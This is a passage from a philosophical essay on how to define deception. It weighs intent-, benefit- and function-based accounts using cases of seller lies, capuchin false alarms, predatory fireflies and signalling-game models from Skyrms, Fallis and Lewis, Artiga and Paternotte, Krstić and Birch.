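The dialogue then turns to people who speak falsely without meaning to. Socrates points out that Achilles tells Odysseus he will sail home in the morning, but soon afterwards talks to Ajax as if he were going to stay. Hippias says that Achilles spoke falsely against his will, because the army's troubles forced him to remain, while Odysseus does it by design. Socrates thinks that Achilles did it by design too. On either view, saying false things on purpose makes someone a willing speaker of falsehood, and Mara does this, as Odysseus does.

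Socrates next argues that people who do something badly on purpose are better than those who do it badly against their will. A runner who goes slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster, and an archer who misses on purpose is better than one who can't hit the target. By the same reasoning, a person who does wrong on purpose would be better than one who does it unwillingly. Socrates concludes that such a person, "if there be such a man", would be the good man. Hippias can't accept this, and Socrates says he can't either.

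The words "if there be such a man" matter because of an argument in the *Gorgias*. If doing wrong always harms the wrongdoer, and people wish only for what is good for them, then nobody does wrong willingly, and every unjust liar is mistaken about her own good. Mara would then be typical. But this sense of "willingly" is more demanding than the one Hippias had in mind, and Mara can be unwilling in that sense while speaking falsely on purpose. Similarly, an archer can hit the target she aimed at and still lose the prize because she was mistaken about which target it was for.

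### Misjudgement and weakness of will

Ines knew that her lie would cost her money, but she thought it was worth it. Another seller, Petra, knows about the grant and wants the highest price she can get. She has decided that it is best to say nothing about the roof. Then Tom frowns at the tiles, she feels ashamed of them, and she hears herself telling him that a builder replaced the roof last year. He believes her and cuts his offer to 285,000.

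| | Mara | Ines | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants from the lie | A higher price | A lower price for a friend | To avoid embarrassment |
| Does she expect it to lower the offer? | No, though she sees a small risk | Yes | Yes |
| Does she think that lying is best, all things considered? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could someone have stopped her by telling her about the grant? | Yes | No | No |

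Philosophers call what happened to Petra weakness of will, or akrasia. Davidson describes it as intentionally doing one thing while judging that, all things considered, another would be better. He thinks it is possible because the reason that moves a person most strongly need not be the one she considers best. Petra had a reason to lie, which was to spare herself some embarrassment, but she had no reason to act on it against her own judgment. In Davidson's view, this is why a person who acts this way can't fully understand what she has done. Mara, by contrast, will know exactly what went wrong when she hears about the grant.

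By Anscombe's test, Petra can't have lied in order to raise the price, because she accepted that the lie would lower it. But she did intend Tom to believe her, since otherwise he would still have thought her roof was old and shabby. So she deceived him intentionally.

Petra is a problem for a benefit condition in a way that Ines is not. If a definition required a deceiver to expect the lie to leave her better off on balance, by her own standards, Ines and Mara would both qualify. But Petra expected to lose 15,000 to avoid an awkward minute, and she thought this was a bad bargain even as she made it. Under that definition, she didn't deceive Tom. A defender could include her only by using the stretched sense of benefit, in which furthering any aim is enough.

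If Socrates' argument in the *Gorgias* is right, Petra's case cannot happen as described. He and Polus agree that people who kill or banish someone do so because they think it is better for themselves than not doing it. If the same is true of lying, Petra must have thought, at least for a moment, that lying was better, and her weakness was a brief misjudgement. Some cases probably are like that. Davidson himself lists self-deception and lack of imagination among the psychological explanations of weakness of will. If Petra talked herself into thinking, only while Tom was frowning at the tiles, that he might have forgotten about the grant, she had a false means-end belief much like Mara's, although she had known better a minute earlier.

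## What do definitions that require a benefit to the sender say when deception does not pay?

The verdicts on Mara, Ines and Petra all depended on what each woman meant Tom to believe. When a female firefly of the genus *Photuris* notices a male of the genus *Photinus*, she may copy the flashes of a *Photinus* female, wait for him to come, and eat him. Biologists call this deception, but we can't apply the same test to it, because a firefly is very unlikely to have intentions about what another firefly believes.

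A definition of deception that doesn't require intention needs another way to satisfy the error condition and separate deception from misleading someone by mistake. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, explain the problem using Mitchell's 1986 definition, which says that deception occurs when a receiver responds appropriately to what a signal usually means, but what it usually means is not the case. A monkey that mistakes a falling branch for an eagle and raises the alarm would then deceive every monkey that runs, a difficulty Mitchell himself saw. Searcy and Nowicki solve it by adding that the receiver's response must benefit the signaller. A benefit here is an increase in fitness, the representation of an individual's genes in later generations. If a signal is false and the signaller gains nothing from that, they call it "error" instead of deceit.

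Searcy and Nowicki's definition suits their question, which is how natural selection makes animal signals honest or dishonest. A false alarm harms or benefits the caller by the same amount whether or not the caller intends anything. They accept that other researchers study intentional deception, and they call what their own definition covers "functional deception". So they could say that Mara's lie was not functional deception without disagreeing with a philosopher who says she deceived Tom on purpose. But several philosophers claim that all deception, by people as well as fireflies, requires a benefit to the sender, and that claim does conflict with saying that Mara deceived Tom.

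### One occasion or a pattern

Mara's lie lost money on one occasion, so it matters whether a definition requires each deceptive act to benefit the sender or only requires that such acts usually do. The wording of the main definitions often leaves this open.

In *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) use their 1985 definition of tactical deception. It is an act from an animal's normal repertoire, used rarely and in an unusual context, so that a familiar companion is likely to misinterpret it "to the advantage of the actor". In one of their examples, a baboon running from an aggressive pursuer suddenly stood alert and stared at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator or a neighbouring group. Nothing was there, but the pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

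In this definition, "likely" clearly applies to the misinterpretation, but it may or may not apply to the advantage. If it does, an act that was likely to benefit the sender can still be deceptive when it brings no benefit. Whiten and Byrne's evidence doesn't settle which reading is right. They wrote to 115 primatologists and collected 75 records because they assumed that any one researcher would have only anecdotes. An anecdote can show what one baboon gained by staring at the horizon on one occasion, but not whether baboons usually gain by it.

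Searcy and Nowicki's conditions seem to describe one exchange, in which a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller. But fitness is hard to measure over one exchange, since a single extra fig hardly changes how many descendants a monkey has. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, take Searcy and Nowicki to require a systematic benefit.

In *Signals* (2008), a draft of the book he published in 2010, the philosopher Brian Skyrms works with signalling games. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver acts on it, and what each of them gets depends on the state and the act. The signals have no built-in meaning and carry information only by changing the probabilities of states. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, quote Skyrms's definition from the published book, where he calls misinformation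 deception if senders send it "systematically" and it "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver".

### Measuring a false alarm

Skyrms measures the information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* as follows:

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂( P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*) )

P(*q*) is the probability of the state before the signal, and P(*q* | *m*) is its probability after the signal. The measure is zero if the signal leaves this probability unchanged, positive if the signal raises it, and negative if the signal lowers it. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state.

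The payoff conditions compare what happens with what would have happened if the receiver had known the truth. Let R(*m*) be what the receiver does on getting the signal and BR(*q*) the best thing the receiver could do knowing the state. In a reconstruction by the philosopher Gregory McWhirter, which Artiga and Paternotte follow, Skyrms requires both of these:

- The sender does better than if the receiver had known the truth: π_S(*q*, R(*m*)) > π_S(*q*, BR(*q*)).
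- The receiver does worse than if it had known the truth: π_R(*q*, R(*m*)) < π_R(*q*, BR(*q*)).

Low-ranking tufted capuchins sometimes raise the alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant animals and lets the callers get more food. Suppose monkeys like these are in a fig tree, and a predator is nearby 20% of the time. They always call when there is a predator, and they call one time in 16 when there isn't. A monkey that hears a call should then raise its estimate of the probability of a predator from 0.2 to 0.8.

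A false alarm therefore carries log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits of information in favour of a predator that isn't there. It also carries −2 bits about the true state, since the probability that there is no predator falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Either change is enough to make the alarm misinformation.

If the other monkeys knew there was no predator, they would go on eating and the caller would get nothing extra. When they scatter, nine times in ten the caller has the best branch to itself and gains 3 units of food. One time in ten it falls in the rush and loses 2. On average, a false alarm gains it 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5 units more than it would get if the others knew the truth, while the others lose the figs they would have eaten. These calls meet all of Skyrms's conditions.

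The calls that lose 2 units also meet these definitions. In the model, the caller's payoff depends only on the state, here "no predator", and on the receivers' response, here "run". The model does not include whether the caller falls out of the tree, so the relevant payoff is the average of 2.5 units, even for an unlucky call.

Now suppose a flock of hornbills moves into the forest. Whenever the monkeys scatter, the birds get to the figs first and usually take what the caller was eating as well. The caller now loses 2 units on nine false alarms in ten and gains 3 on the other, for an average of −1.5. The monkeys make the same call as before, their companions still run from a predator that isn't there, and the call carries the same 2 bits of misinformation. But it no longer benefits the caller on average, so by Skyrms's conditions it is no longer deception. With these payoffs, the call stops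 counting as deception when fewer than 40% of false alarms benefit the caller.

| False alarm | Did this call pay? | Do such calls pay on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the birds, caller gains 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Before the birds, caller loses 2 | No | Yes |
| After the birds, caller gains 3 | Yes | No |
| After the birds, caller loses 2 | No | No |

Both ways of applying the condition have odd results. If each call has to benefit the caller, a monkey that fools the whole troop but gains nothing because it slips off a branch has not deceived anyone. If the pattern of calling has to benefit the caller, a monkey that fools the whole troop after the birds arrive has not deceived anyone, even though it eats well.

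Biologists have a good reason to prefer the pattern. In the replicator dynamics, one of Skyrms's models of evolution, the share *p* of a population that follows a strategy changes at a rate of *p* times the difference between that strategy's average payoff and the population's average. Suppose one monkey in ten raises false alarms and the rest get a payoff of zero. Before the birds arrive, the population average is 0.25, and the share of false callers grows at a rate of 0.1 × (2.5 − 0.25) = 0.225 in the model's units. After the birds arrive, the population average is −0.15, and the share shrinks at a rate of 0.135. False alarms spread or die out because of their average payoff, and one bad fall matters only through its small effect on that average.

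Even after the birds arrive, though, some monkeys keep raising false alarms for some time, to their own detriment, because false alarms used to benefit the caller. To say that these monkeys are deceiving their companions, we need a definition that takes the behaviour's history into account, as function-based definitions do.

### Mara's single lie

Mara ended up 15,000 worse off than if Tom had known the truth, so on this occasion her lie fails the condition on the sender's payoff. It may also fail the condition on the receiver's payoff, since it may leave Tom better off. In Searcy and Nowicki's terms, her lie would be an "error", the word they also use for a false alarm about a falling branch.

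It is much less clear whether the pattern passes the test, because her lie belongs to several patterns. Falsely telling buyers in her market about a new roof loses 10,000 on average, so her lie fails if that is the pattern. But lies that sellers tell about their houses may well make money on average, so it may well pass if the pattern is that broad. Inheritance helps to settle which pattern matters for the monkeys, because false callers have offspring that call in the same way, but nothing similar settles it for a woman who is selling one house.

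Suppose we average over lies about new roofs in the seller's own market. Another seller, Nora, has a house just like Mara's in a town where 90% of buyers would pay extra for a new roof. She tells the same lie in the same hope, but her buyer happens to want the renovation grant, so she also loses 15,000. In her town the lie gains 7,500 on average. Nora would then count as having deceived her buyer, while Mara would not count as having deceived Tom, even though their cases differ only in what other buyers in their towns want.

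Requiring a systematic benefit also causes a problem if Mara's lie is the only one of its kind. Artiga and Paternotte point out that this requirement excludes one-off deception, and people are good at making up new lies to suit the situation.

A defender of the condition could answer that people learn. Skyrms also models learning, with individuals becoming more likely to repeat an action the more it has benefited them. If Mara sold a house every month, she would notice that offers fell when she mentioned a new roof, and she would stop mentioning it. This explains why she would stop lying, but she lied in the first place because she expected to gain 7,500. A definition could refer to the expected gain instead of the actual one, but it then wouldn't apply to fireflies, which don't have such expectations.

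### Why require a benefit at all?

Fallis and Lewis accept the broad view that a deceptive signal is a misleading signal that benefits the sender. They argue that the benefit plays the role that intention plays in the traditional definition. If a sender benefits from misleading a receiver, some mechanism, such as selection pressure, reinforces the signal, so the receiver is not misled by accident. They admit that it would be better to say what deception is without explaining why it happens, but they think some kind of explanation is what distinguishes deceptive signals from those that merely mislead.

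Zack M. Davis makes a similar defence in the online essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*. He wants to distinguish signals optimised to make receivers predict wrongly from signals that happen to mislead on a particular occasion. In his reading of signalling games, rewarding a behaviour just means making it more frequent, so no mind has to enjoy the reward. The first predatory firefly to copy another species' flash may have done so by chance. But it got a meal, which helped it pass on whatever made it flash that way, so later generations catch prey the same way.

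This argument supports requiring a benefit to the sender but not a cost to the receiver. Fallis and Lewis drop the cost requirement because it would exclude white lies and because the receiver's loss does not explain why anyone sends the signal.

It also shows why Mara is an awkward case for them. Tom has a false belief because she intended him to, and this is no more an accident than if she had profited from the lie. She fails their condition even though her case fits their reason for it.

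### Better off than what?

Whether a deceptive signal pays also depends on what the sender's payoff is compared with. Skyrms compares it with what the sender would have got if the receiver had known the truth, but Fallis and Lewis think this is the wrong comparison.

They imagine a species whose females signal their type to males, who then decide where to mate. An amphibious female gets 0 if the male knows her type, 4 if he takes her for a land-dweller, and 12 if her signal is uninformative and he plays safe by taking her to the beach. Suppose she pretends to be a land-dweller three times in eight, reveals her type three times in eight, and sends the uninformative signal the other two times. Pretending gets her 4 instead of 0, so it passes Skyrms's test. But 4 is less than her average payoff of 4.5, and under the replicator dynamics a signal with a below-average payoff becomes rarer. Since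 selection works against the false signal, she could well be sending it by accident.

A lie can benefit the sender even when her overall strategy does worse than honesty would. Suppose that half of the amphibious females in this species claim to be land-dwellers, while one land-dweller in five sends the amphibious signal and gets 0 instead of 12. By Skyrms's test, the amphibious females who pretend to be land-dwellers are deceiving the males, because they get 4 instead of the 0 they would get by telling the truth. But if the two types are equally common, the whole strategy averages 5.8, compared with 6 for always telling the truth. A defender of the pattern therefore has to decide whether the pattern is one signal in one situation or everything the sender does.

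The comparison can also exclude too much. In another game, an amphibious female would get 10 if the male knew her type, but the species has only two signals. The one she shares with purely aquatic females gets her 2, and the one land-dwellers use gets her 5. Neither signal can tell the male her type, so claiming to be a land-dweller is the best she can do. When she does this two times in seven, her average payoff is about 2.9. The false claim earns more than that average, so selection makes it more common. Fallis and Lewis call it deception, but Skyrms's test excludes it because she gets less than she would if the male knew her type.

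They compare deceiving with the sender's other options, and this comparison fits the argument about explanation much better. But it makes no difference for Mara, who would have kept the 300,000 by telling Tom the truth or saying nothing.

Benefit is also not enough by itself, as the fireflies show. In Davis's version, a male enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing otherwise. At first only mates flash, so when a mutant predator flashes, the male becomes certain that there is a mate. If all the predators copy the flash and the males adapt, a flash will mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then doubles the probability of both a predator, which is there, and a mate, which isn't, so it carries 1 bit in favour of each.

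Skyrms would still call the flash misinformation, because it makes a false state more probable. Fallis and Lewis say that the male has simply learned that the area isn't empty, and that the flash is no longer misleading or deceptive. The predator may still be catching prey this way, but on their view she is only being sneaky. They admit that this is a counterintuitive result they have to accept. It is a serious difficulty, because fireflies were a standard reason for dropping intention from the definition of deception. Davis is less concerned about whether the word "deceptive" applies. He thinks the important thing is that the predator's use of the signal is still optimised to make the information that signals carry less accurate.

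### Deceivers among honest senders

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, offers a variant that replaces misinformation with misuse. A sender misuses a signal if the true state is more probable, and some false state less probable, when the signal comes from that sender than when it comes from an average member of the population. As in Skyrms's definition, the sender must also benefit and the receiver must lose.

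In the fig tree, a call from an average monkey means a predator with probability 0.8. Suppose only three in ten of one monkey's calls are genuine, and her companions don't know this. When she calls and there is no predator, someone who knows her habits and recognizes her call would put the probability of the true state, no predator, at 0.7. Her companions would put it at 0.2, so she is misusing the call.

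On McWhirter's definition, if all the monkeys raised false alarms equally often, none would be misusing the call, so none would be deceiving. He holds this because receivers have learned to respond to the way the population uses the signal. Fallis and Lewis disagree, and the example seems to support them. If every monkey raises a false alarm on one in 16 of the safe occasions, a listener can know this and still go from thinking a predator unlikely to thinking it very likely each time a companion raises a false alarm to get the figs.

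Artiga and Paternotte object that McWhirter's definition depends only on how a population uses a signal at one time. If a sudden mutation made a tenth of the monkeys misuse the alarm call, and they happened to benefit, they would immediately count as deceivers. Artiga and Paternotte think this would be more like a collective error, since no monkey would be making the call because of its misleading effect.

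Comparing Mara with other senders doesn't make her case count as deception either. Most sellers who say that a builder replaced the roof last year are presumably telling the truth, so she misuses the sentence. But McWhirter still requires the sender to benefit, and Mara doesn't benefit.

### Any combination of gain and loss

Artiga and Paternotte reject the benefit condition altogether. They argue that a definition should, other things being equal, cover what both scientists and ordinary speakers call deception, in humans and other animals. They then look for examples with every combination of gain and loss.

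It is fairly easy to find cases in which the receiver may lose nothing by being deceived. A chimpanzee called Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with a rival, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp made Nikkie leave him alone, it would be natural to say that Yeroen deceived him, but we don't know that Nikkie lost anything. Similarly, a predator that overlooks a twig-like insect may lose nothing if there is plenty of other prey.

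For the deceiver, they rely first on human lies, including those that people tell at a cost to themselves. They have found no real case of an animal without intentions whose deception harms it, or even of one whose deception helps both sides, so they invent some:

- **Both sides gain.** Tiny organisms drag dead ants to where cows will eat them, and once inside, they help the cow to digest its food.
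- **Only the receivers gain.** A few monkeys can spot a stealthy predator that the others miss, and they warn the troop with the call for a different predator. The troop flees in a way that suits the wrong danger but is better than staying put, while the call draws the predator's attention to the caller.
- **Both sides lose.** Ants mark their queen with a scent that normally signals an intruder, and other workers kill her. The scent is costly to the ants that produce it, and the workers have killed a relative.

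These examples are weaker than they look. Artiga and Paternotte themselves say that spiteful and altruistic traits would have to evolve by helping relatives. Fallis and Lewis reply that in such cases the sender's genes benefit, and that they and Skyrms count this as a benefit to the sender. Searcy and Nowicki also define fitness in terms of genes. If benefit is understood this way, the monkey that endangers itself to warn its relatives may satisfy the condition.

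Human lies are much harder to handle this way. Mara's loss doesn't help her genes, and neither do many of the kind or careless lies people tell strangers. In a footnote, Fallis and Lewis discuss people who deceive intentionally without benefiting in any respect, and concede that the signalling-games framework "may not be able to capture such instances of deception". They answer that people typically mislead others because they benefit from it, so the requirement still applies to the vast majority of human cases.

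That may well be true, but it is a claim about what usually happens. Fallis and Lewis consider the possibility that Skyrms's test gives the right answer in most cases, and reply that if he had really identified what deception is, "there should not be any exceptions". By the same standard, even one seller who deliberately deceives a buyer and gains nothing shows that benefit is not what makes an act deceptive.

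Artiga and Paternotte accept that deceivers tend to gain and their targets tend to lose. They think biologists in the field can use these gains and losses as clues, since there is often no other way to tell whether a false signal is more than a mistake. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), they add that signalling games encourage the wrong kind of definition, partly because a stick insect can deceive a bird without sending it a signal. Both papers define deception by function instead of benefit. Natural selection can give a function to an insect's shape, and they think a person's intention can give one to a lie.

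## Can misleading be the function of behaviour that harms the deceiver?

The monkeys that keep raising false alarms after the hornbills arrive lose food by doing so. They keep calling because earlier false alarms made other monkeys run from a predator that wasn't there, and the callers got the figs. Function-based definitions of deception rely on this kind of explanation.

In the historical sense, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Artiga and Paternotte use the example of the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts only because they pumped. With tools, the explanation is usually somebody's intention. A screwdriver is for turning screws because someone meant people to use it that way, even if nobody ever does.

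Not every useful effect is a function. Garson, in *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, points out that noses hold up glasses, but only as a lucky side effect, since that isn't why people have noses. A thing can also have a function it can't perform. A stomach that shuts down after a drug overdose still has the function of digesting food.

On Artiga and Paternotte's definition, something is deceptive if and only if it meets two conditions:

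- Its function is to misinform someone, or to keep them from learning something.
- It does misinform someone.

A signal, a lie or the shape of an insect's body can have the function of misleading. If nobody believes a lie that has this function, it is only an attempt to deceive.

The condition about function separates deception from error. When a capuchin wrongly thinks a predator is nearby and raises the alarm, the others flee needlessly, just as they do when a capuchin raises the alarm to get at their food. But monkeys give sincere alarms because such calls have been right often enough, so the function of those calls is not to misinform others. The definition distinguishes the two kinds of call without mentioning what either caller gains.

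Natural selection can favour a misleading trait only if its effects help copies of the relevant genes to spread. But an individual animal that misleads others may be worse off for it, for instance because it is doing something that used to be beneficial.

### What a lie is for and what it gets

In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) builds on his 2023 account of human deception. He separates the function of deceptive behaviour, which is to mislead, from its result, which is what the deceiver gets by misleading.

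He illustrates this with the western hog-nosed snake. If a show of aggression doesn't drive a predator away, the snake rolls onto its back, thrashes about and lies there with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. The predator takes it for dead and leaves. This meets all four of his conditions:

1. The behaviour has a result, usually one that benefits the deceiver.
2. It produces that result by misleading.
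3. Its function in that context is to mislead.
4. Partly because it has this function, it helps to mislead someone.

Behaviour is deceptive if and only if it has the function of misleading and actually misleads someone. The conditions about the result are not necessary, but they explain why the snake plays dead. The snake may also fool a passing animal that had no interest in eating it. It gains nothing from this, but it still deceives the animal, because the function of playing dead is to mislead.

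In one of his human examples, a con man tells you that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, and asks you for 10 dollars to cover the transfer fee. If you believe him but don't have 10 dollars, he has deceived you and got nothing. He can also get the money without deceiving you, if you see through the story but send it out of pity.

| On this occasion | Snake and predator | Con man, no money sent | Mara |
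|---|---|---|---|
| Does the behaviour get the usual or intended result? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it get that result by misleading? | Yes | No | No |
| Is its function to mislead? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her intention can give it one |
| Does it mislead someone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Krstić includes the result because he thinks some people intend the result of deceptive behaviour without intending to mislead anyone. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils, which people found beautiful. Pupils also widen when a person looks at someone sexually attractive. He argues that the women looked beautiful because their eyes gave a false impression of arousal. They couldn't have known this, so they didn't intend to give that impression, but he thinks they still deceived people. He compares them with the *Photuris* firefly, which flashes and gets a meal without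 knowing why the meal comes.

Belladonna is also poisonous, so if he is right, these women were harming themselves to produce a false impression unknowingly. But the example depends on a hypothesis about why large pupils are attractive. If people simply liked dark eyes, the women didn't mislead anyone about how they felt.

### A habit that no longer pays

Krstić takes his idea of function from Garson's generalised selected effects theory. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that contributed to its "differential reproduction or differential retention within a population".

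Differential reproduction is familiar from evolution. If stripes deter biting flies, and striped zebras therefore had more offspring than plain ones, then deterring flies is the function of the stripes. Differential retention covers things that don't reproduce but can outlast their rivals, such as connections between brain cells. It also allows behaviour to acquire a function during an animal's lifetime through operant conditioning, in which rewards make the behaviour more frequent. Competitors must belong to a population, meaning that they affect one another's chances of survival, so the rocks in a pile don't qualify.

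The theory clearly implies that monkeys who raise false alarms just after the hornbills arrive are deceiving their companions, even though the calls harm the callers themselves. The monkeys still make these calls because earlier false alarms misled other monkeys, so misleading is still the calls' function.

It is harder to say how long this would remain true. Artiga and Paternotte favour a version of the historical view on which functions explain why a trait has persisted in the *recent* past. They need this partly because deceptive traits tend to be unstable, as their targets get better at detecting them. But they concede that there may be no principled way to decide what counts as recent. If the monkeys' descendants were still raising false alarms thousands of generations later, something else would probably be keeping the habit going, and misleading might no longer be its function.

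People have habits like this too. For 20 years, Leo, an estate agent, has told viewers that another buyer is coming at four, when there is no other buyer. In his first year he noticed that saying this got him quick offers, and now he says it almost without thinking. Recently, buyers in his town have become so tired of bidding wars that they leave when they hear about a rival. Leo is losing sales because of the lie, but he blames the economy.

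On Garson's theory, misleading viewers is still the function of what Leo says, because he kept saying it when misleading them worked well, and kept saying it for that reason. It still misleads them, so he deceives them. Krstić follows Garson in holding that the function of the heart is to beat, and that the circulation of the blood is a beneficial result. A heart that keeps beating while blood pours from a cut artery performs its function without the usual result. Leo's line about the other buyer likewise still misleads viewers, but without the usual benefit to him.

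This comparison assumes that a thing's function is its nearest relevant effect. Krstić acknowledges that some philosophers disagree and think that certain functions are more distant effects. They might say that the function of Leo's line is to sell houses, which it is now failing to do. But the line could have both functions, misleading viewers and selling houses. Artiga and Paternotte allow for this in *Deception as Mimicry* when they discuss traits that hide an animal from both its prey and its predators. Leo deceives his viewers as long as misleading them is one of his line's functions.

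### A first lie

Ivo is four and has never lied before. He hasn't had lunch, but he tells his grandmother that he has, because he thinks children who have eaten their lunch get ice cream. She believes him, so she doesn't give him lunch, and there is no ice cream in the house.

Ivo meant his grandmother to believe something false, and she does, so he has deceived her on an intent-based definition. But Garson holds that nothing in biology has a function until it has gone through a few rounds of selection, and Ivo's lie hasn't gone through any.

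Looking for the lie's function in Ivo's earlier behaviour may not help. He has been talking for a couple of years, mostly to inform people, and he has learned that adults do useful things when he tells them he is cold or hungry. If his lie gets its function from this history, its function is to inform his grandmother, and her false belief is an error, like the panic after a sincere false alarm. That can't be right, because he misinformed her on purpose.

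Krstić wouldn't want this conclusion, because he says that his view applies equally to intentional and unintentional deception, and that functional descriptions capture people's intentions. But if only past success can give behaviour a function, he needs to find some past success that gives Ivo's lie its function.

He could look for it in our ancestors. A baby's first heartbeat has a function because of what hearts did for earlier generations. In the same way, a child's first lie may have a function because earlier people gained by lying. Some researchers have suggested that deception helped drive the evolution of human intelligence. But whether Ivo deceived his grandmother would then depend on human prehistory. He wouldn't have deceived her if lying were a by-product of general cleverness and selection had never favoured lying itself.

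Ivo's own thinking might also have been a kind of selection. He considered telling the truth, considered lying, and chose the lie for the effect he expected it to have. Krstić allows that processes comparable to natural selection can give things functions. However, Garson's functions depend on what a thing has actually done, and the lie hadn't done anything yet when Ivo chose it.

Artiga and Paternotte's simpler answer is that an intention alone can give an act a function. When Bill Clinton said that he had not had sexual relations with "that woman", the function of his words was to produce a false belief, because he intended them to. In their later paper they apply this to sentences that nobody has said before. A liar imitates what an honest person would say if the sentence were true, even if no honest person has ever said it.

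David Livingstone Smith, who has a rival functional theory of self-deception, thinks that only copies of earlier things can have functions, so a one-off intention can't give something a function. This is hard to accept for tools, because the first screwdriver was for turning screws before it had turned any. Its maker's intention explains why it existed, just as Ivo's intention explains his lie.

Accepting this makes the idea of function less unified. The function of a false alarm is an effect that earlier alarms had, while the function of Ivo's lie is an effect he expected. It also means that for deliberate lies, a function-based definition relies on the same fact as an intent-based one. The advantage of the function-based definition is that it also covers fireflies and, if Krstić is right about them, the women who used belladonna.

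Krstić can therefore either accept that intentions give acts functions or deny that all successful deliberate lies are deception. The first option seems to have much smaller drawbacks. He would have to go beyond Garson's theory, but he could still use it for everyone who misleads others without meaning to.

### What Mara's lie was for

If an intention can give an act a function, then misleading Tom was a function of Mara's lie in the roof case, because she meant her words to give him a false belief. The lie performed that function. Raising Tom's offer was also a function of the lie, because she intended that too, but the lie failed to raise it. Similarly, a knife made for cutting rope and opening tins can be good at one and useless at the other. Artiga and Paternotte's definition requires only that the lie succeed at misleading, so Mara deceived Tom.

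If only past success can give behaviour a function, the answer depends on what kind of behaviour Mara's lie was. She has probably benefited from other lies, and if this one belongs with those, its function may be to mislead. But if it belongs with telling buyers about new roofs, which she has never done before, it has no history in her life. A benefit-based definition raises a similar difficulty about which pattern to choose, except that here the pattern is in the past. Counting only past success also has the strange consequence that a woman who had never lied could not deceive anyone with her first few lies, however carefully she planned them.

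Function-based definitions also correctly imply that Mara doesn't deceive Tom if she honestly passes on her letting agent's mistake, because misleading people is not the function of sincere reports.

Krstić borrows an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin to explain why such cases don't count as deception. You want to shoot your donkey, which shares a field with your neighbour's. If you confuse the two and shoot your neighbour's, you have shot it by mistake. If you aim at your own but it moves as you fire and you hit your neighbour's, you have shot it by accident. When Mara is honest, Tom gets his false belief by mistake. When she lies, she misleads him on purpose, and only later finds out that this was against her own interests.

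### Self-deception that does no good

The problem with deceiving oneself on purpose is that the victim knows about the plan. Krstić avoids this problem because his account doesn't require a plan. On his view, people deceive themselves when what they do has the function of misleading and it misleads them. For instance, a man who is bad at his job blames each failure on his boss. He may notice that this makes him feel better without noticing that it does so by misleading him.

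He also discusses parents who lost a child to leukaemia and have deceived themselves into thinking that the death was their fault. He says this doesn't seem to bring them any benefit, real or perceived, and he uses the case against theories on which self-deception has to serve the self-deceiver. Someone might reply that guilt can be easier to bear than the thought that nothing could have been done. If so, the parents do benefit, though they also suffer terribly. But that is a guess about their psychology, and it would be odd if we had to confirm it before we could say that they were deceiving themselves.

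If self-deception like this does only harm, we might expect natural selection to have removed it. Krstić answers that selection takes time, and that a society can tolerate a harmful tendency or make up for its effects. This helps explain why the tendency persists, but not why misleading is its function. The theory of function he uses requires that misleading at some point helped the tendency spread or survive.

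Krstić's best reply may be that the parents' self-blame comes from a general tendency to reinterpret painful events. If this tendency usually relieves people's distress by misleading them, and persists for that reason, then misleading is its function even when the result is terrible. The parents would then resemble Leo, whose habit has continued after the conditions in which it worked have gone. But if the tendency had never benefited anyone, and the parents didn't intend to mislead themselves, we would have no reason on his theory to call this self-deception. He admits that it isn't always clear whether a self-deceiver's behaviour has the function of misleading, and he leaves the question of how to tell for later work.

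### Exploiting what someone has learned

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, also drops the requirement that the deceiver benefit, but he avoids the word "function" because philosophers disagree about what functions are. He thinks biological deception is a sender's strategic exploitation of a receiver. The receiver responds to a signal in a way that is beneficial in some other situation, and does so only because the signal makes that situation seem more probable. The sender must be following a strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that can pass from one generation to the next. Selection must have maintained this strategy at least partly because of what the receiver's response achieves, but it doesn't matter who benefits.

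His example is the pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa that lives in family groups. Adults make a purring call when they feed their chicks, and the chicks learn to associate it with food by the age of 14 days. They respond more when they are hungry, and they learn faster if researchers play recorded purrs whenever food arrives. Once the chicks have left the nest, the adults also purr when they have no food. When they do this in the minutes after an alarm call, for instance, the young birds hurry towards them and away from the predator.

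The fledglings come to a purr because doing so has got them fed before, not because it has saved them from predators. The adults exploit this, and the fledglings benefit. Artiga and Paternotte had to invent animals whose deception helps those they deceive, so a real example is useful. It is less certain that the adults lose anything. An adult that purrs to another bird's chick may draw the predator's attention to itself, but Birch says there isn't enough evidence to know whether this reduces the adult's lifetime reproductive success.

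He objects that Artiga and Paternotte's original definition can count honest animals as deceivers. Suppose a species has a single alarm call for leopards and eagles. When a leopard comes, the call raises the probability of a leopard but also of an eagle, and there is no eagle. If raising the probability of anything false counts as misinformation, and the call's function is to put listeners in that misinformed state, the caller is deceiving them, even though it is telling them as much as it can. On Birch's definition it isn't, because the listeners' response has benefited them both when there was a leopard and when there was an eagle.

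Artiga and Paternotte have since changed their definition to meet this objection. To count as deception, behaviour must now have the function of producing a state that represents the world falsely, so leaving someone unsure which of two things is true isn't enough. Keeping someone from learning something is no longer enough either. Neither change affects Mara's case, because she gave Tom a plainly false belief.

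Birch's definition includes the monkeys after the hornbills arrive, because selection maintained their strategy in the past. It may also include Leo, if estate agents pass on his line about the other buyer. But it excludes one-off signals that aren't part of any strategy, such as Ivo's.

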